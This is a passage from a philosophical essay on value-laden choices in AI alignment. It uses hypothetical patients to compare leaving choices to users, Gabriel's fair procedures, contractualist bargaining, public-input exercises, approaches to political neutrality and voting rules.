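Instructions also don't cover what an assistant should do about things a user mentions in passing. Suppose a user asks for a synonym and mentions that she has hardly eaten for three days. An assistant that supplies only the synonym has followed her instruction perfectly. The developer may think that an assistant shouldn't comment on her health, and some users would agree, but that is a view about what people owe one another. It would be hard to defend to someone who thought the assistant was there to do her good.

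The developer can therefore avoid choosing a theory of well-being for many tasks, provided it claims only to offer a useful and obedient tool. It no longer avoids that choice if it claims that the assistant improves people's lives and cites their ratings or their wish to return as proof, since flattery raised both.

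## Whose values an AI system should serve

A developer that claims to improve people's lives has to rely on some view of what is good for them, so no choice of objective is neutral. This does not necessarily mean that some people's values will be imposed on everyone else.

The fact that choosing an AI system's objective is value-laden doesn't show that some people's values must rule. Suppose four housemates take turns to choose dinner. This arrangement rests on a view about fairness, and a housemate who thinks the best cook should always decide will reject it, but nobody's taste in food rules the house. To show that some people's values must rule, one would also have to show that nobody can choose the objective fairly, justify it to people who disagree, or leave it to each user. The conclusion may well be true of a company whose staff choose the objective among themselves and whose product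 people can't easily avoid.

A health assistant might have three users. Two of them, Leo, a convinced hedonist, and Agnes, a religious ascetic, have arthritis. A painkiller would ease their pain but make them drowsy. Leo wants it. Agnes would rather pray with a clear head, and she regards enduring pain as part of her devotion. The third user, Tom, belongs to Agnes's religious community. He is asking about his six-year-old daughter Ida, who also has arthritis, and he wants her to manage without painkillers.

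### Leaving it to each user

The assistant can ask Leo and Agnes what matters to them and advise each accordingly. It can tell Leo about doses and help Agnes find exercises that ease the stiffness, while warning her if the disease threatens her joints. Neither has to live by the other's view of a good life. The developer can defend this design as respecting adults' authority over their own bodies.

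The design fails when Tom asks about Ida. Tom is the user, but Ida is the one in pain, and a six-year-old has no settled view of what makes a life good. If the assistant follows Tom's values, it lets him accept pain on her behalf. If it follows her wish for the pain to stop, it will probably give her Leo's answer. It could try to predict her views as an adult, but those depend partly on how Tom brings her up. The developer therefore needs a view about what children need and how much their parents may decide.

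Leaving things to the user also fails when users' interests conflict. If Leo's and Agnes's assistants both try to book the last appointment at a clinic, they can't both succeed. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) pointed out that research had mostly focused on aligning AI with a single human operator, which leaves out such conflicts. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want assistants to be "reasonably steerable", which means following their users without severely or permanently harming other people or stopping those people's AI agents from achieving their goals. Almost everyone can accept such a limit, but Tom doesn't think he is harming Ida, so it doesn't settle her case until somebody decides what counts as harming a child.

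Even with Leo and Agnes, the assistant has to work out what their values are. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences are a poor record of people's values, because a ranking of options shows what someone would choose but not why. Agnes turns down the painkiller so that she can pray. Another patient might turn it down because his friends would think him weak. An assistant that records only preferences will treat the two alike, although the second patient might welcome encouragement to take it. Rankings also make moral disagreements look like differences in taste, because they leave out the reasons people could examine and answer.

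Edelman and colleagues also object to lists of principles in plain English, because a principle such as "Be helpful" doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what justifies a person's values and how those values fit together, and would distinguish them from passing tastes, fads and addictions. If a user mentioned healthy living, the assistant would find out whether she cared about vitality and the joy of moving or about perfect blood tests. They want companies, markets and governments to use such models too, so that a user's wish for connection isn't reduced to a platform's count of daily users and then to a revenue target.

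Edelman and colleagues say that a thick model imposes no particular vision of flourishing, and compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves but not what they can say. That seems right for Agnes, whose reasons the model would record. But a grammar also rules out some sentences, and Leo, who thinks that liking something is as good a reason as any, may object to a model that treats his tastes as less than values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

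### Gabriel's three procedures

Ida's case calls for a principle that people with different values could accept. Gabriel doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found it, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everybody, so a powerful AI system that followed it would impose it on people who didn't accept it. He suggests looking instead for principles people could regard as fair, and discusses three procedures for finding them.

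One approach is to look for principles that people already share, whatever their reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. A right to health care gives the assistant a reason to tell Tom about treatments for Ida. But the rights with wide support are rights against being harmed, and their scope is limited. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe people, so it is unclear what they require of an assistant.

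Gabriel also considers a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The agreement was partly verbal, because interpretations of these principles differed substantially. Leo and Agnes can both endorse avoiding harm, for example, even though he thinks the harm is the pain and she thinks it is the clouded mind. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented, so most of the people affected may not agree even on the wording.

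Another procedure is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this is appealing because people can't favour themselves if they don't know who they are. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

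Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, Tom would not know whether he was the parent or the child, so he would have a reason to protect children from avoidable pain. But he would not know his religion either. If enduring pain brings people closer to God, as Agnes believes, the veil hides the most important fact about the case. Rawls could have people choose shares of primary goods without judging whole lives, but the assistant still has to advise Tom about his daughter's pain.

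The third procedure, social choice, combines people's different views. An AI system could continually add up everyone's ethical preferences, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an idealised version of this. Gabriel sees formidable obstacles, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and economists have proved that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

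Gabriel is more hopeful about discussing and voting on general principles. Voting treats people as equals, and it can make a principle legitimate without showing that it is correct. A principle that people have endorsed can bind them in a way that a well-argued proposal doesn't. The public, rather than Tom or the developer, would then decide how the assistant should respond to parents who refuse pain relief for a child. But the public might decide badly. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices.

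### Claims and contracts

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), develop the idea of fair procedures further. They argue that two popular targets for alignment, people's intentions and the slogan "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several people. They also think both targets lack the right kind of justification, because they neglect the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that an AI system should instead follow principles that come from fair processes and that its developers can justify publicly. On this view, Tom's intentions can't settle what the assistant does, because Ida has a claim too.

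AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Applying this to Ida's case means deciding how strong her claim to relief is compared with Tom's claim to raise her in his faith. Leo would say that hers is much stronger, since pain is one of the few things that are bad in themselves. Agnes might think that a child loses more by growing up outside the faith. A fair process can hear both of them, but whoever weighs the claims must rely on some view of what is at stake for Ida.

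Levine and colleagues would instead ask what the people affected would agree to. They think of a contract as an agreement that people join freely because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. One way to define the ideal contract *x* is as the one with the highest value of

Π Δuᵢ(x), multiplied over every person *i*

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person *i* gains compared with having no agreement. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution.

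Suppose an AI system is planning services for a village whose only patients are Leo and Agnes. It can fund a pain clinic or home visits.

| | Pain clinic | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's gain | 6 | 3 |
| Agnes's gain, by her own values | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of the gains | 7 | 6 |
| Product of the gains | 6 | 9 |

The sum favours the clinic, while the product favours the home visits, which help both patients. The product also avoids a problem that arose in the choice between mentors and shorter hours for Maya and Leo. If Agnes's numbers should be doubled because she cares more intensely, the sum favours the home visits by 9 to 8. Doubling anyone's numbers doubles the product for both options, so their ranking stays the same.

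But the result depends on what the numbers measure. If the system counted only pleasure, Agnes might gain 6 from the clinic and still 3 from the visits, and the clinic would win by 36 to 9. Levine and colleagues assume that benefits consist in preferences or welfare, and they mention other standards, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If Leo could afford private treatment that would give him a gain of 2, the clinic would add only 4 to that and the visits only 1. The clinic would then win by 4 to 3, and Leo would get the plan he prefers because he has more money.

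Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use shortcuts, such as simulating a negotiation or applying a rule that stands in for one. They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach the collaborator. In half of the cases, the hard ones, following the usual rule would prevent an outcome that benefited everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that followed rules did poorly on the hard cases. Models that first chose between the two methods were still highly accurate, though less so than those that always simulated a negotiation, and wrote shorter answers.

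The researchers had decided which answers were right, so the experiment shows that models can apply a contractualist standard, but not that the people affected would accept the results. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) relates this gap to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a decision by reasoning alone and arguing with the people it affects. It also reports that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest centring the approach on impartial deliberation. That would reduce the advantage Leo gets from his money and suit Ida better, since a six-year-old can't bargain for herself. Someone would still have to argue her case, and Tom would argue it differently from a children's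 doctor.

### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, the participants came from 19 countries and ranked four possible replies on subjects where values matter. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and made some changes to the Spec where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update* notes persistent disagreement about what content is acceptable and about political engagement.

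The broad agreement is some evidence that the Spec doesn't merely reflect the tastes of OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI reviewed the proposed changes internally and decided which to adopt, and LLMBase observes that organisations more easily adopt suggestions that fit their existing values. If Agnes had taken part and objected that the model assumes comfort is good, OpenAI could have recorded her objection and kept the assumption.

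Moral Graph Elicitation is a more elaborate exercise, designed to find the values behind people's first answers. Edelman and colleagues describe how a language model interviewed participants about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would attend to when choosing a reply. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of the resulting values to another would become wiser in that situation. The organisers combined these judgements into a graph to find the values that the group as a whole considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

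That figure is impressive, but the interviews may have removed some of the disagreement. Some participants who had wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl what the Bible says ended up with considerations such as whether she could consult trusted mentors or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Edelman and colleagues regard an answer based on what the Bible says as an ideological statement with a value underneath. For Agnes, "because scripture says so" may be the value itself. Replacing it with mentors and conscience makes the answer easier for other people to accept but removes the authority she was appealing to.

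Exercises that keep people's original wording have the opposite problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines Collective Constitutional AI, in which one proposed principle was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that AI should not be trained on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The paper treats these as contradictory, but someone could support both, and the wording alone doesn't show what their supporters wanted. The paper also points out that elections, courts and public records hold lawmakers to account, while these exercises have no comparable safeguards. Organisers need a way to tell bad-faith submissions from unpopular but legitimate views, since a sincere principle such as "Do not assume that pain is bad" could easily be mistaken for a prank.

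MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a more general criticism by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who argue that when reasonable people disagree about morality, neither crowdsourcing, nor training on human ratings, nor a written constitution gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy. The criticism seems fair for a survey that a company runs and interprets itself. A public body that had to follow the survey's result and answer to voters would have a better claim to legitimacy, even if its decisions were no wiser.

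### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, for several reasons. The ideal of neutrality itself endorses values such as tolerance. Moderate views are a political position too, and silence helps whichever side is stronger. Training data and human raters also introduce biases, and because a language model's answers vary at random, a model that was neutral on average could still take sides in a particular reply.

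These reasons apply to different kinds of neutrality. The point about silence concerns neutrality of effect, which almost no policy achieves. The point about tolerance doesn't rule out neutrality of justification. Fisher and colleagues concede that this second kind may be possible for someone who accepts values such as tolerance, so their argument doesn't fully support their title.

They add that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it, which they rate on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. Applied to a question about the painkiller, the techniques would work roughly like this:

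| Technique | What the health assistant would do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | Explain what arthritis is | Clarity, control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out the case for relief and the case for a clear head | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Recommend relief and add that this assumes comfort comes first | Safety, fairness |
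| Uniform neutrality | Give Leo and Agnes the same answer | Control |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each an answer that fits their own values | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Come with a published account of its general leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Be one of many assistants with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

The techniques only partly carry over to well-being. Refusing to answer looks worse in medicine, because a patient who gets no answer about a painkiller may stay in pain, while a voter who gets no answer about abortion can still vote. Uniform answers also look worse, since the same recommendation can't suit both Leo and Agnes. Reflecting the user's own values looks better, because Agnes's decision mostly affects Agnes, while a citizen whose assistant confirms all his prejudices votes on how other people live. But none of the eight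 techniques helps much with Ida. Reflective neutrality would give Tom the answer he wants, and reasonable pluralism would describe both sides and leave the decision to him.

Someone also has to decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions about voting, conspiracy theories and political opinions, and on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought models should respond directly to the statements about rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of those cases, and the researchers counted this against it. Many people would agree with them, but a government that rejects some of those rights would say that they took sides when they designed the test.

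Neutrality through diversity would allow different communities to have their own assistants, so Agnes's community could train one on its teachings and Leo could use another. This would suit Agnes well as long as she could switch if she changed her mind. Fisher and colleagues warn that social and economic barriers could keep some perspectives out, that users would need to know each system's leanings, and that some systems might be unsafe. The arrangement would also give whoever controls a community's assistant considerable power over members who have doubts. Ida would get the assistant her father chose, unless some rule applied to every assistant that advises parents.

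### Values in the procedures

A vote on that rule would raise questions about values before anyone cast a ballot.

Ida is too young to vote. Agnes's community might win a vote in its own region but lose a national or global one. Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented, and the result could depend on the answer.

*How do the votes count?* Suppose 100 people rank three rules for parents who refuse pain relief for a child.

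| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Recommend relief | Describe both options | Follow the parent |
| 35 | Follow the parent | Describe both options | Recommend relief |
| 25 | Describe both options | Follow the parent | Recommend relief |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the assistant will recommend relief. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and there is a runoff between the other two, "follow the parent" beats "recommend relief" by 60 to 40. If the options are compared in pairs, "describe both options" wins, beating "recommend relief" by 60 to 40 and "follow the parent" by 65 to 35. Each method produces a different winner from the same preferences.

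Voters can't choose to keep AI out of decisions about children if that option isn't on the ballot. Organisers can narrow the choice without meaning to. When OpenAI invited teams to design democratic processes for AI, it wrote that "Laws encode values and norms to regulate behavior." Most of the teams then set out to produce general principles, and *Bringing AI participation down to scale* suggests that this wording was probably the reason. A parent who wanted to discuss one hospital's assistant would have had little opportunity to do so.

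So a procedure can't make the choice of objective neutral. But its defenders can reply that people often accept a procedure while rejecting its result. Candidates who lose elections usually concede even though they still think the voters were wrong. The 89% who found Moral Graph Elicitation fair did not need to agree about abortion. Similarly, Tom could campaign for "follow the parent", lose, and accept that the assistant will recommend relief, because he had an equal say and can try again. He would have to share some of his opponents' values, such as political equality, but not their view of what is good for his daughter.

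This is a good reply to the inference that some people's values must rule, though it has limits. If Tom believes that his religious leaders have the final say over the community's children, he has no reason to accept the vote. A group that loses every vote may reasonably stop considering the procedure fair, especially if an AI system applies the result everywhere at once without local exceptions. Constitutional rights and a chance to appeal would help, but people will also disagree about which rights to protect.

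Even if Tom accepts the vote, the developer can tell him only that the public chose the rule by a procedure he took part in. The vote doesn't show that relief is better for Ida.
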